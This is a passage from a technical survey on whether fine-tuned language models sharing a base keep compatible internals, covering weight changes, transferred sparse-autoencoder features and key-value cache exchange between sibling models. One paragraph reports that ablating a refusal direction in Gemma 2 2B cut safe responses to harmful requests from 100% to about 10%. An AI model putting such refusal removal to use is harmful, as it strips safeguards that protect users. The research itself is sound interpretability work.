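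Other researchers have studied why some fine-tuned models are easier to merge. *Will it Merge?* (2026) identifies the base model's prior knowledge as a key predictor. This is probably because a model needs to change less to learn a task it can already mostly do. In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that success also depends on the merging method and on the other model in the merge. Across five methods, the most consistent predictor of success was whether the two tasks' gradients agreed, meaning that training on either task would push the weights in similar directions.

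### How far different kinds of training move a model

Developers mostly fine-tune in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce written examples, as DeepSeek's distilled models did with text from R1. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. Reinforcement learning usually changes a model much less than supervised fine-tuning does.

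After reinforcement learning, the cosines Tsatsos measured were at least 0.9998, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 1°. After distillation they were 0.79 to 0.96, or about 16° to 38°. The distance between the hidden states of a reinforcement-learning model and its base was 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. These numbers come from a preliminary run with less complete records than the main study, and all the reinforcement-learning models came from one project, SimpleRL-Zoo. The cosines may also overstate how close the distilled models are to their bases, because a few very large coordinates can dominate a cosine.

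Reinforcement learning also changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, covering ten models and seven algorithms. Training changed only 5% to 30% of the parameters, spread across nearly all the weight matrices. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of the weights of DeepSeek-V3-Base after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged.

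These shares depend on how a change in a weight is defined. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Mukherjee and colleagues used a fixed cutoff, treating two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which hides real changes to very small weights. Zhu and colleagues used a test that adapts to each weight's size and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. They counted 53.8% of weights as unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, whereas *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 77.36% for the same model using the fixed cutoff.

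Much of the apparent stability is due to rounding. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), rounding to bfloat16 erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 therefore stays the same unless training moves it by about 0.00008. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) tracked Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 during reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 1% of its bfloat16 weights changed from one update to the next, although many more changed in the 32-bit copy that the training software keeps. The rounded weights are what matter for compatibility if the developer releases them and users run them.

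Researchers agree less on why the changes are so small. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute them to the training data, because a model that learns from text close to what it would write anyway has little to change. They found that explicit penalties for straying from the starting model had little effect, but Zhu and colleagues include such a constraint in their explanation. Learning rates are also low, because larger steps can make reinforcement learning unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the rate, most of the weights' apparent stability disappeared. The models in their sample with the fewest unchanged weights, at 36% and 38%, came from a project that trained for more than 3,000 steps. A long or aggressive run may therefore move a model further than the SimpleRL-Zoo results suggest.

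Two studies of hidden states also found that reinforcement learning changed models less than another form of training did. In *RL's Razor* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning performed about equally well on the new task, but their similarity to the base was 0.94 and 0.56 respectively. *PRISM* (2026) reports CKA above 0.998 at every layer after reinforcement learning, for versions of Granite, Llama and Nemotron-H. Mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on selected data, changed the same three models more, and in different layers for each.

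But both scores compare only how a model's hidden states relate to one another, so they would give the reordered twin a perfect score against the original, even though the twin misreads the original's messages. Tsatsos's cosines are better evidence about coordinates because they compare the numbers position by position.

Wu and colleagues found that two 7-billion-parameter models trained with reinforcement learning merged poorly, even though such training changes the base model very little. The merged model scored below the two models' average on GSM8K with every method they tried. Two models from supervised fine-tuning improved when merged, though they had started from lower scores. The two reinforcement-learning updates were nearly at right angles in almost every layer. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in unrelated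 directions.

Wu and colleagues suggest that each run learns its own fragile shortcut, which averaging destroys. Part of the drop could have a simpler cause, since a plain average of two such updates keeps only half of each. The merged model therefore moves back towards the base and loses some of what its parents had learned. Neither explanation requires the siblings to have different coordinates.

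### Whether a base model's features still describe its chat version

A more detailed test uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of a few of them. Features often correspond to recognisable concepts. A dictionary depends on the coordinates of the model it was trained on, so it would fail on an otherwise identical model whose coordinates had been reordered.

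Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained dictionaries on the middle layers of base models and applied them to the chat versions. They replaced the chat model's hidden states with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the next token, on a scale from 0% (as bad as setting the hidden states to zero) to 100% (no loss). For Mistral 7B, the base dictionary recovered 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The smaller Qwen1.5-0.5B gave similar results.

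Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that this scale makes almost any reconstruction look good, because it compares reconstructions with zeroing a whole layer, which does extreme damage. They also left out tokens with unusually large hidden states, which made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks. The base dictionary failed on those tokens, and the errors spread through the model. For Mistral 7B, training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens was enough for it to handle all tokens about as well as a chat dictionary trained on 800 million.

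The base model's dictionary did not transfer at all to the chat version of Google's Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights. Starting from the same checkpoint evidently isn't enough for a dictionary to transfer if later training changes the weights too much.

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They measured the share of variation in the hidden states that the base dictionary failed to explain. In the base model, switching from web text to conversations raised that share by about 5 percentage points. Switching to the chat model added only another 2 to 3 points, so most of the increase came from the unfamiliar kind of text. The share rose very little at either step in the Qwen2.5 models,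 perhaps because Alibaba had already included many conversations in their pretraining.

Similar hidden states explain only part of this success. For 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, the cosine similarity between the base and chat models' hidden states was below 0.9. The base dictionary still captured much of the change on those tokens, but the features active in the two models overlapped by only 10% to 50%. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and adds few new ones.

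Two other studies support parts of this account. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features in the layer studied. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* shows that many features an earlier method had labelled as new in Gemma 2 2B's chat version were also in the base model.

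Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests during fine-tuning, which makes refusal a useful test case. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features from the base model's dictionary that responded most specifically to harmful requests in the chat model. Only five of these were also among the top 64 in the base model. When they combined the 64 features into one direction and removed it from the chat model's hidden states, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. However, this direction had a cosine of only 0.51 with the refusal direction measured directly in the chat model. The base's features were therefore enough to suppress most refusals, but they did not fully describe how the chat model represents refusal.

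## Passing a key-value cache between models with the same base

A direct test of whether two models with the same base share internal coordinates is to give one model the key-value cache that the other produced while reading a text, then ask it questions about that text. If it can answer them, agents from different developers could pass on what they have read without writing it out. Researchers have run such tests since 2024, and most of the models could use each other's caches to some extent, though the receiver's score fell by anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

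### How the receiver takes over the cache

Suppose a document has 4,000 tokens, a question about it has 20, and both models have 28 layers. With KVComm, the method of Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, the sender might transmit its keys and values from 20 of the 28 layers. In those 20 layers, the receiver's queries can attend to the document's 4,000 entries and the question. In the other eight, they can attend only to the question, so all the receiver's information about the document enters through the 20 layers.

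Rotary position embedding has already rotated each borrowed key to fit its place in the document. The document occupies positions 0 to 3,999, so the receiver numbers the question from 4,000 in every layer, including the eight without borrowed entries. Restarting at 0 in those eight had mixed effects on the scores. Giving the borrowed entries wrong positions does much more harm. In a test by Shi, Zheng and Lou, one copy of Qwen3-8B read some documents and wrote a note, and a second copy answered questions from the note's cache. With uncorrected positions, the second copy did worse than with no information. Correcting them brought its score close to what it would have been from the text.

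A cache is also far larger than the text it comes from. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports a 27-megabyte cache for a Qwen3-8B prompt of about 184 tokens, or roughly 150 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the cache for the 4,000-token document would take about 600 megabytes, while its text takes less than 20 kilobytes. Sending fewer layers reduces the size in proportion, but the exchange still makes the most sense between machines with a very fast connection.

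### Choosing which layers to send

KVComm gives each layer a score and sends the layers with the highest ones. The score starts from how much attention the question pays to the document in layer *l*:

*Â*<sub>l</sub> = (1 / *H*|*Q*|) Σ<sub>h</sub> Σ<sub>q</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> *a*<sub>l,h,q,c</sub>

Here *H* is the number of attention heads, |*Q*| is the number of tokens in the question, and *a*<sub>l,h,q,c</sub> is the attention weight that head *h* gives to document token *c* when it processes question token *q*. Shi, Chiesa and colleagues rescale the result so that the lowest layer gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and call the rescaled value *A*<sub>l</sub> here for short. They combine it with a bell curve that favours the middle of the model:

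*P*<sub>l</sub> = exp(−(*l* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

*S*<sub>l</sub> = *αA*<sub>l</sub> + (1 − *α*)*P*<sub>l</sub>

The centre *μ* is half the number of layers, and *σ* is 10. The curve adds most to the scores of the middle layers because early layers mostly capture surface patterns and late layers specialise in predicting the next word, so the middle ones should hold the meaning that transfers best. In practice the curve matters little. For Llama models *α* was 1, which removes the curve, and for Qwen and Falcon models *α* was 0.8. In a 28-layer model, an *α* of 0.8 means the curve adds 0.2 to the score of the middle layer and about 0.08 to that of the last. One document with one question was enough to choose the layers for a pair, and using up to 128 examples brought no improvement.

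The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The scores are F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The table compares five pairs of siblings with pairs of identical models. "Written messages" means that the sender summarised the document for the receiver without knowing the question. The last column shows what share of the benefit of reading the full text the cache recovered, calculated from the rounded scores.

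| Sender and receiver | No communication | Written messages | Cache, 70% of layers | Full text | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B: huihui-ai to suayptalha | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B: two copies | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: Arcee to DeepSeek | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: yuvraj17 to Team-ACE | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.42 |
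| Llama 3.1 8B: two copies | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Falcon3 7B: ehristoforu to huihui-ai | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Falcon3 7B: two copies | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: Orion-zhen to Bespoke Labs | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: two copies | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The publishers in each sibling pair are unconnected, and none of them prepared its model for the exchange. When DeepSeek's distilled Llama model was given a cache written by a model from the American company Arcee, it got 88% of the benefit of reading the text itself. The figure was 91% when the cache passed between two copies of the underlying Llama model, so most of the shortfall came from leaving out 30% of the layers. Leaving out layers also caused most of the shortfall in the Falcon and Llama 3.2 pairs.

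The difference in weights hurt the Qwen pair much more. Its receiver, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, was trained on long reasoning traces, which moves a model further from its base than reinforcement learning does. But DeepSeek's Llama model was also trained on such traces and lost little, so this can't be the whole explanation. The Team-ACE model, by contrast, did better with the cache than with the document, perhaps because the sender was better at reading comprehension.

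The Qwen pair was also unusually sensitive to the choice of layers. With the cache from only 30% of layers, it scored 0.02, worse than the 0.13 it reached with no communication. With 70% of layers picked at random, it scored 0.14 instead of 0.41. For the Llama 3.2 pair, random choice made little difference at 70% (0.62 instead of 0.65) but a large one at 30% (0.18 instead of 0.46). Adding layers sometimes lowered the score, as with the Falcon siblings, which scored 0.63 with half the layers and 0.55 with 70%.

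A receiver can use several caches at once by placing them one after another. When Shi, Chiesa and colleagues added a second sender, a "jailbroken" Qwen2.5-7B from a third publisher, the Qwen pair's score with 70% of layers rose from 0.41 to 0.50. Across three such groups, a second sender improved 17 of 27 results.

The comparison with written messages favors the cache because the sender has to write its summary without seeing the question, and may leave out what the receiver needs. The sender could forward the whole document instead, and in four of the five sibling pairs the receiver did better with the full text than with the cache. The cache mainly saves computation, and the researchers report that using it takes 2.5 to 6 times less than reading the text.

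### Why a cache works better than a replaced hidden state

Shi, Chiesa and colleagues also tested an earlier method by Ramesh and Li, which sends a single vector. The receiver replaces the hidden state of its last token with the sender's. With this method, the Qwen siblings scored 0.00 on all eight tasks, including two on which the receiver alone had scored about 0.35. Averaging the two states instead was almost as bad for this pair.

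Different coordinates explain only part of this failure. Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, whose coordinates match exactly, also fell to 0.02 on HotpotQA when one replaced its last hidden state with the other's. But they kept scores of 0.35 and 0.32 on the two tasks where the siblings dropped from about 0.35 to zero.

The method's main weakness is that it replaces the hidden state of the receiver's last token with the sender's. By the later layers, this state holds most of what a model needs to produce its next word. The researchers showed this by setting individual hidden states in Llama models to zero and measuring the effect on accuracy. In the receiver, the state also encodes the question. The sender was not given the question, so the replacement removes the question and supplies only one vector's worth of the document.

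A passed cache leaves the receiver's own hidden states in place and adds entries for its attention heads to attend to. A key from the other model that doesn't match a query tends to get little weight, so the receiver can partly ignore entries it cannot use. But attention weights always add up to 1, so thousands of poorly matched entries can together take a large share of attention away from the question. This may be why the Qwen siblings scored 0.02.

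Sending the hidden states of all the document's tokens avoids overwriting the question. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, this worked when the receiver inserted states from early layers into its own early layers, but the receiver then needed nearly as much computation as if it had processed the document itself. Inserting them into later layers saved computation but sharply lowered the scores.

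### Taking over the whole prompt

KVComm assumes that the receiver has never seen the document. In a company that runs several models, the receiver may have access to the text, and the company may only want to avoid processing it twice. Reusing a cache shortens an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's prefill from 4 seconds to 0.08 for a 40,000-token input on one graphics processor. *DroidSpeak* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024; revised for a 2026 conference) tested whether this works between models with the same base.

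The researchers used eight pairs of models with the same base, built on Llama, Mistral and Phi models of up to 70 billion parameters. Each pair was either a base model and its fine-tuned version or two fine-tuned versions. They kept only tasks on which the receiver was better than the sender, because otherwise there would be little reason to switch models.

In the first test, the receiver took over the sender's cache for the entire prompt and immediately started writing its answer. It usually did better than the sender alone but much worse than with its own cache. On HotpotQA, most pairs lost more than half their score.

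Liu and colleagues then reused the cache in one layer at a time and let the receiver compute all the others. On average, only 11% of layers were critical, meaning that reusing their cache lowered F1 by more than 10%. The critical layers differed from one pair of models to another but stayed largely the same for different inputs to the same pair.

The receiver could recompute only the critical layers, but it would need the hidden states that enter each one, for every token in the prompt. If it has skipped the earlier layers, it has to get those states from the sender. Each layer's hidden states take up two to four times as much space as its keys and values. They also differ somewhat from what the receiver would have computed, and the error spreads to the layers above.

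In one pair, the critical layers were 16 to 18, 20 and 25 to 27. Recomputing only these would require borrowed hidden states at three points: layers 16, 20 and 25. Recomputing everything from 16 to 27 requires them only at layer 16, and the final error was much lower even though the receiver then recomputed five layers that were not critical. DroidSpeak therefore always recomputes one unbroken group, which it chooses as follows:

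1. The operator takes 50 example documents from HotpotQA.
2. For each unbroken group of layers, the receiver recomputes that group, reuses the sender's cache for the rest and answers the questions. A model with 32 layers has 528 such groups, and testing them takes about three hours on one processor. Moving in steps of two layers cuts the time to about a third.
3. For each group size, the operator keeps the group with the best score.
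4. The operator then picks the smallest group that keeps the score within 5% of the receiver's own.

One pair needed 11 recomputed layers by this rule. In a 32-layer model, 11% would be only three or four layers, so the share of critical layers understates how many must be recomputed. Some of the extra layers are included to keep the group contiguous. Others may be needed because small errors in many reused layers add up, which testing one layer at a time cannot detect.

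With such groups, prefill was 1.7 to 3.1 times faster than full prefill, and the answers were nearly as good. Groups chosen on HotpotQA also worked on other tasks. In the pair the researchers checked, scores were within 4 points of those with groups chosen on the task itself, and the average difference was 2 points. In another test, one Llama sibling wrote Python functions and another checked them. Recomputing only part of the cache shortened the wait for the first token by a factor of 2.7 without lowering the share of problems they solved.

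DroidSpeak's success in reusing another model's hidden states helps explain Ramesh and Li's failure. A model can use hidden states from another model with the same base if it takes them for the entire prompt, so that it loses no information about the question. The coordinates of hidden states therefore seem similar enough between such models for at least one handover of this kind.

### Changing the weights and nothing else

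KVComm's scores also depend on the missing layers, and in DroidSpeak's first test the sender had processed the question as well as the document. In KVShareArena, Shi, Zheng and Lou isolated the effect of the weights by keeping the receiver and the text the same, sending every layer, and changing only which model had written the cache. The receiver always processed the question itself.

They also varied the preceding text. In one version, the model that wrote the cache read all the passages in order. In the other, it read each passage alone, and the receiver got the separate caches joined together. The table gives F1 scores with Qwen3-8B as the receiver and no repair of the cache. Qasper is a set of questions about scientific papers.

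| Writer of the cache | HotpotQA, read in order | HotpotQA, read separately | Qasper, read in order | Qasper, read separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 0.559 | 0.394 | 0.417 | 0.397 |
| Its base model, Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.484 | 0.361 | 0.353 | 0.381 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.315 | 0.410 | 0.344 |

Alibaba's Qwen3-8B lost only 6% of its score on HotpotQA and 2% on Qasper when it used the cache from DeepSeek's model, which had processed the passages in order. This is the best result so far for an unmodified cache passed between models from two large developers. With the cache from its own base model, Qwen3-8B lost 13% and 15%, possibly because both chat models had learned to handle instructions and the base model had not. When the passages were processed separately, DeepSeek's caches gave worse results than the base model's.

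Shi, Zheng and Lou repeated the separate reading with six pairs of models and three sets of questions. After they corrected the positions, using a cache from another model with the same base lowered F1 by 0.008 on average and by 0.035 at worst. The average slightly understates the harm from switching models, because reading passages separately had already removed much of the benefit of reading them. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B kept only 3% of that benefit even with its own caches, so another model's caches could remove almost nothing more.

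The losses were many times larger in a control with unrelated weights than between models with the same base. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct has the same architecture as Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, so the cache fits, but the two models come from different pretraining runs. Caches from the coding model lowered F1 by 0.165 to 0.214. The control covers only one pair of models, with 100 questions per set, and a coding model may also process ordinary text less well. Still, it is good evidence that shared weights make the cache usable and that a shared architecture is not enough.

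Exchanging caches among many siblings is also difficult because a repair trained on one model's caches may not work as well on another's. KVPacket, a repair that Shi, Zheng and Lou tested, surrounds each passage with a few trained tokens. When it was trained on the receiver's own caches but used on another model's, its score fell significantly in 12 of 18 tests, by up to 0.146. The answers remained fluent but contained errors that a user could easily miss, such as the wrong actress or a year attached to the wrong event. Retraining KVPacket for the model that wrote the cache restored the score but took about 20 hours on a graphics processor.

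DroidSpeak also needs separate tests for each pair. If any of ten siblings may write a cache for any other, there are 90 ordered pairs, and testing them at three hours each would take 270 hours. Some other repairs don't need pair-by-pair testing. One of them, CacheBlend, recomputes about 15% of the tokens and showed no significant loss in any of the 18 tests. But it needs the original text, so it doesn't work for a receiver that has only the cache.

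### Habits that travel with the cache

The cache also carries behavior that the sender learned in training. Zhou and colleagues showed this with short histories of records. One record might give a duration of 12 hours, and a later one might change it to 18 and refer back to the earlier unit. A complete answer had to give the right number and unit in the right format, and then stop. Each model answered 240 questions about the current value, once from its own cache and once from its partner's.

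| Model answering | Complete answers, own cache | Complete answers, partner's cache |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.2% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 72.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 83.3% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 85.8% | 33.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B base | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each pair consists of a chat model and its own base model. Many of the largest changes concern format. Qwen3-4B-Base gave 219 invalid answers on its own, often repeating the same token, but none when it used the chat model's cache. Qwen3-8B-Base, by contrast, gave 17 invalid answers on its own and 229 with the chat model's cache. All the prompts used the chat models' formatting, which may be why the base models behaved so erratically.

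Some errors were in the content of the answers. In the 60 cases where Qwen3-8B needed the earlier unit, it gave the outdated quantity 15 times with its base model's cache and once with its own. In 80 questions, the later record concerned a different object or property and should not have affected the answer. Gemma answered with that record's value all 80 times with its base model's cache and 33 times with its own.

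Zhou and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity of the caches. For both Qwen pairs, it averaged about 0.92 for keys and 0.82 for values, yet only the larger model lost accuracy. Gemma's caches were the least similar, at 0.67 for keys and 0.64 for values, and it lost the most accuracy. Low similarity may be a useful warning, but models with very similar caches can evidently still give different answers.

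The other two of the five pairs each consisted of Qwen3.8-27B and an earlier Qwen release. Most changes were small, but one was a clear gain, from 72.5% to 82.9% on Qwen3.6-27B's cache.

*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) examines these habits across 12 tasks and three models. When a base model used its fine-tuned version's cache, it took on most of that version's learned conventions and much of its other learned behaviour. Writing in lowercase was one of the weaker cases, reaching only about 48% in Qwen2.5. When the fine-tuned models used their base's cache, most of the learned behaviour disappeared. Exchanging more of the cache tended to produce a larger effect.

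This probably accounts for part of DroidSpeak's loss from reusing a whole cache. The receivers were specialists that did better than their senders on the task, and reusing a cache for the whole prompt would have replaced some of what made them specialists. Agents that exchange documents but keep their own roles would probably be safer computing their own system prompts and questions and borrowing only the document's cache. Even then, how the sender processed the document may affect how the receiver uses it.

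### Why the studies disagree

The studies reach different conclusions partly because the receiving model processed different amounts of the prompt. In DroidSpeak's first test, the receiver processed none of the prompt itself and often lost more than half its score on HotpotQA. In KVShareArena, the receiver processed the question, and Qwen3-8B lost 6% on the same kind of questions when it used DeepSeek's cache. The comparison is rough because the models also differ, but the gap is large.

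DroidSpeak and CacheBlend can repair a cache because the system still has the document or the sender's hidden states for it. They show that models with the same base can reuse each other's computation. KVComm is a more relevant test of communication because its receiver has no other source for the document. But its results are less complete, since Shi, Chiesa and colleagues report scores for at most 70% of layers and did not test whether a repair could make up the rest.

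How good a result looks also depends on the baseline. The Qwen2.5 siblings scored 0.41 on HotpotQA. Liu and colleagues would report this as 23% below the receiver's score with the full text. It is also three times the score without communication, which is the relevant comparison for an agent that cannot get the document any other way.

Strict scoring can make a change in format look like a loss of information. When Gemma used its base model's cache, 109 of its 240 answers lacked the required format, but 75 of those gave the right quantity. Accepting answers without the format would raise its score from 33.8% to 65.0%, still well below the 85.8% it scored with its own cache. Comparing only the first token of each answer is too lenient. When Qwen3-8B used its base model's cache, every first token was the same as with its own cache because all the answers opened with the same punctuation, but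 29 of the 240 answers were different.

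## How compatibility weakens with further training, new sizes and new generations

Two models with the same base can often use each other's caches, but developers keep training their models, release them in several sizes and eventually replace the base. Further training after a release usually leaves an old cache at least partly usable. Direct exchange between models of different sizes is usually impossible or useless, with one unexplained exception among the Qwen3 models. If the models come from different pretraining runs, using the other model's cache sharply lowers the receiver's scores, even if the architecture is the same.

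### Three versions of DeepSeek-V4-Flash

DeepSeek has published three checkpoints of the 284-billion-parameter model V4-Flash: a base model, the April 2026 preview and the further-trained July version, V4-Flash-0731. Tao and colleagues ran the preview on lists of records and gave its unmodified cache to each of the other two. Each record paired two single-token words, such as "yet" and "vector". The receiver processed only the question, which asked for the word paired with a given key. The table shows the percentage of 192 questions each model answered correctly at each list length.

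| Length of list (tokens) | Preview, own cache | July version, own cache | July version, preview's cache | Base model, preview's cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 99.0 | 88.0 |
| 2,000 | 99.0 | 92.2 | 96.4 | 91.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.9 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 81.8 |
| 16,000 | 79.2 | 50.5 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| 32,000 | 55.7 | 25.5 | 31.3 | 35.4 |

The preview did better on this task than its successor, the July version. From 2,000 tokens upwards, the July version did better with the preview's cache than with its own, but still worse than the preview. Some of the preview's advantage therefore comes from its cache, and the rest must come from how it processes the question.

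The base model scored 0% with its own cache because it typically restated the question. The cached text included an instruction to return only the value, and the preview had learned to follow such instructions. With lists of 4,000 tokens, the correct word typically ranked about 16,500th among the base model's candidates for its first answer token when it used its own cache, and second when it used the preview's.

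Despite its gains, the July version also lost some of its correct answers, 8% at 16,000 tokens and more than a quarter at 32,000. To see why most answers stayed correct, Tao and colleagues measured the correct token's lead in raw score over its nearest rival. At 4,000 tokens, the borrowed cache typically reduced this lead by one point, but most correct answers had started with a larger lead.

Tao and colleagues also compared the July version's full set of next-token probabilities when using each cache, scoring the difference from 0 (identical) to 100. For record lookup, the average difference rose from 2.9 at 512 tokens to 30.6 at 32,000. For ordinary web text, it stayed between 3.0 and 3.7 at every length. A model can often guess the next word of an article from the last few words, but it can get an arbitrary pair of words only from the cache.

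Results on ordinary questions were mixed. The July version's F1 score (out of 100) fell from 69.3 to 66.3 on HotpotQA and from 61.7 to 54.7 on 2WikiMQA, both of which require facts from several articles. It hardly changed on MultiFieldQA, where each question concerns a single document. Part of the loss came from the software, since saving and reloading the July version's own cache lowered the score by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 1.3 on 2WikiMQA. That leaves about 2.0 and 5.8 points attributable to the change of weights.

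Some of the lost points reflect changes in style. When asked which of two bands was still together, the July version answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache but used a full sentence with the preview's cache, which cut its F1 from 1.00 to 0.40. Other lost points reflect real errors. In one case, the model gave the city associated with a man when the question was about the man's father.

### How the difference builds up through the layers

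A borrowed cache can affect a late layer of the receiver in two ways. The layer's keys and values differ from what the receiver would have computed, and the hidden state entering the layer has changed because earlier layers also used borrowed entries. Tao and colleagues separated these effects at three of the July version's 43 layers by swapping in only the borrowed cache, only the altered hidden state, or both. They measured the squared change in the attention output as a percentage of the output's squared length.

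| Layer | Borrowed cache only | Altered hidden state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1.2% | 14.2% | 13.9% |
| 37 | 1.9% | 47.3% | 53.0% |
| 42 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% |

At all three layers, the altered hidden state had more than ten times the effect of the local cache. This fits the first-order estimate for fine-tuned models, in which differences accumulate from layer to layer, and helps explain why DroidSpeak recomputes a group of consecutive layers.

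The same effect makes late repairs difficult. Tao and colleagues picked four questions that the July version got wrong only with the borrowed cache. Restoring its own cache in layers 36 to 42 corrected one, and restoring it in layers 0 to 27 corrected two. Replacing the attention outputs of layers 36 to 42 with those from a run on its own cache corrected all four, but a system would have to complete that run first. Four selected cases are too few to show which layers matter most.

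Compatibility also varied between updates of other models. The later 1017 version of DeepSeek's 552-billion-parameter V4.1-Flash could use its predecessor's cache almost as well as its own up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, it found 61.5% of the records with the old cache and 66.1% with its own. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 was far more sensitive. Its score fell only from 87.5% to 80.2% with 512-token lists, but at 32,000 tokens it lost 78% of the answers it had previously got right.

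Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with stronger retrieval preserve their answers better. That is plausible, but they tested only four updates, which also differed in how the developers had trained the models. In the Qwen update, for instance, the old model wrote out its reasoning before answering, while the new one answered directly.

### Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B

Models of different sizes usually have caches of different shapes. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are an exception because both have 36 layers, with eight key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B also match each other, with 28 layers. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) used both pairs to test exchanging caches directly between sizes.

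Khare's method, CacheFuse, has both models read the same multiple-choice question. The receiver then answers from a weighted average of the two caches:

*K*<sub>blend</sub> = *θK*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *θ*)*K*<sub>r</sub>

*V*<sub>blend</sub> = *θV*<sub>s</sub> + (1 − *θ*)*V*<sub>r</sub>

The subscripts s and r stand for sender and receiver. At *θ* = 0 the receiver uses only its own cache, and at *θ* = 1 it uses only the sender's. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Guessing would score about 25%.

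| Sender and receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Full replacement | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to 4B | 91.2 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 91.7 (*θ* = 0.6) |
| Qwen3-4B to 8B | 87.0 | 91.2 | 39.2 | 91.7 (*θ* = 0.5) |
| Qwen3-1.7B to 0.6B | 73.9 | 52.7 | 24.4 | 61.1 (*θ* = 0.2) |
| Qwen3-0.6B to 1.7B | 52.7 | 73.9 | 23.7 | 74.7 (*θ* = 0.1) |

Qwen3-4B kept 94% of its accuracy above chance when it used Qwen3-8B's cache, but Qwen3-8B kept only 21% when it used Qwen3-4B's. The two smallest models could not use each other's caches at all, even though their shapes match just as well.

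The 83.5% probably overstates how well Qwen3-4B can use the cache of the larger Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B had processed the question and all the options, so its cache may already have indicated the answer, and Qwen3-4B may only have had to pick the matching letter. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, full replacement lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 41.1% to 27.8%.

Qwen3-8B also failed less completely with Qwen3-4B's cache than its score of 39.2% suggests. When just 10% of the blend was its own cache, its score rose to 77.3%. If the other 90% had been noise to Qwen3-8B, it would probably have drowned out the 10%, as seems to have happened when Qwen3-0.6B sent its cache to Qwen3-1.7B and the same proportions gave 23.6%. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B therefore seem to share much of their coordinate system in both directions, but Qwen3-8B needs something that Qwen3-4B's cache lacks.

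### Why a blend can beat both models

Averaging two keys averages the attention scores they produce. For a query *q* from the receiver,

*q* · *k*<sub>blend</sub> = *θ*(*q* · *k*<sub>s</sub>) + (1 − *θ*)(*q* · *k*<sub>r</sub>)

Suppose the receiver's own keys give the relevant word a score of 2 and a distracting word a score of 3, so it attends more to the distracting word. The sender's keys give them 6 and 3. An equal blend gives 4 and 3, which corrects the mistake. On another question, the receiver's keys might correct the sender's. If the two models tend to make different mistakes, the blend can answer more questions correctly than either model alone. This works only if the sender's keys encode information in roughly the way the receiver's queries require.

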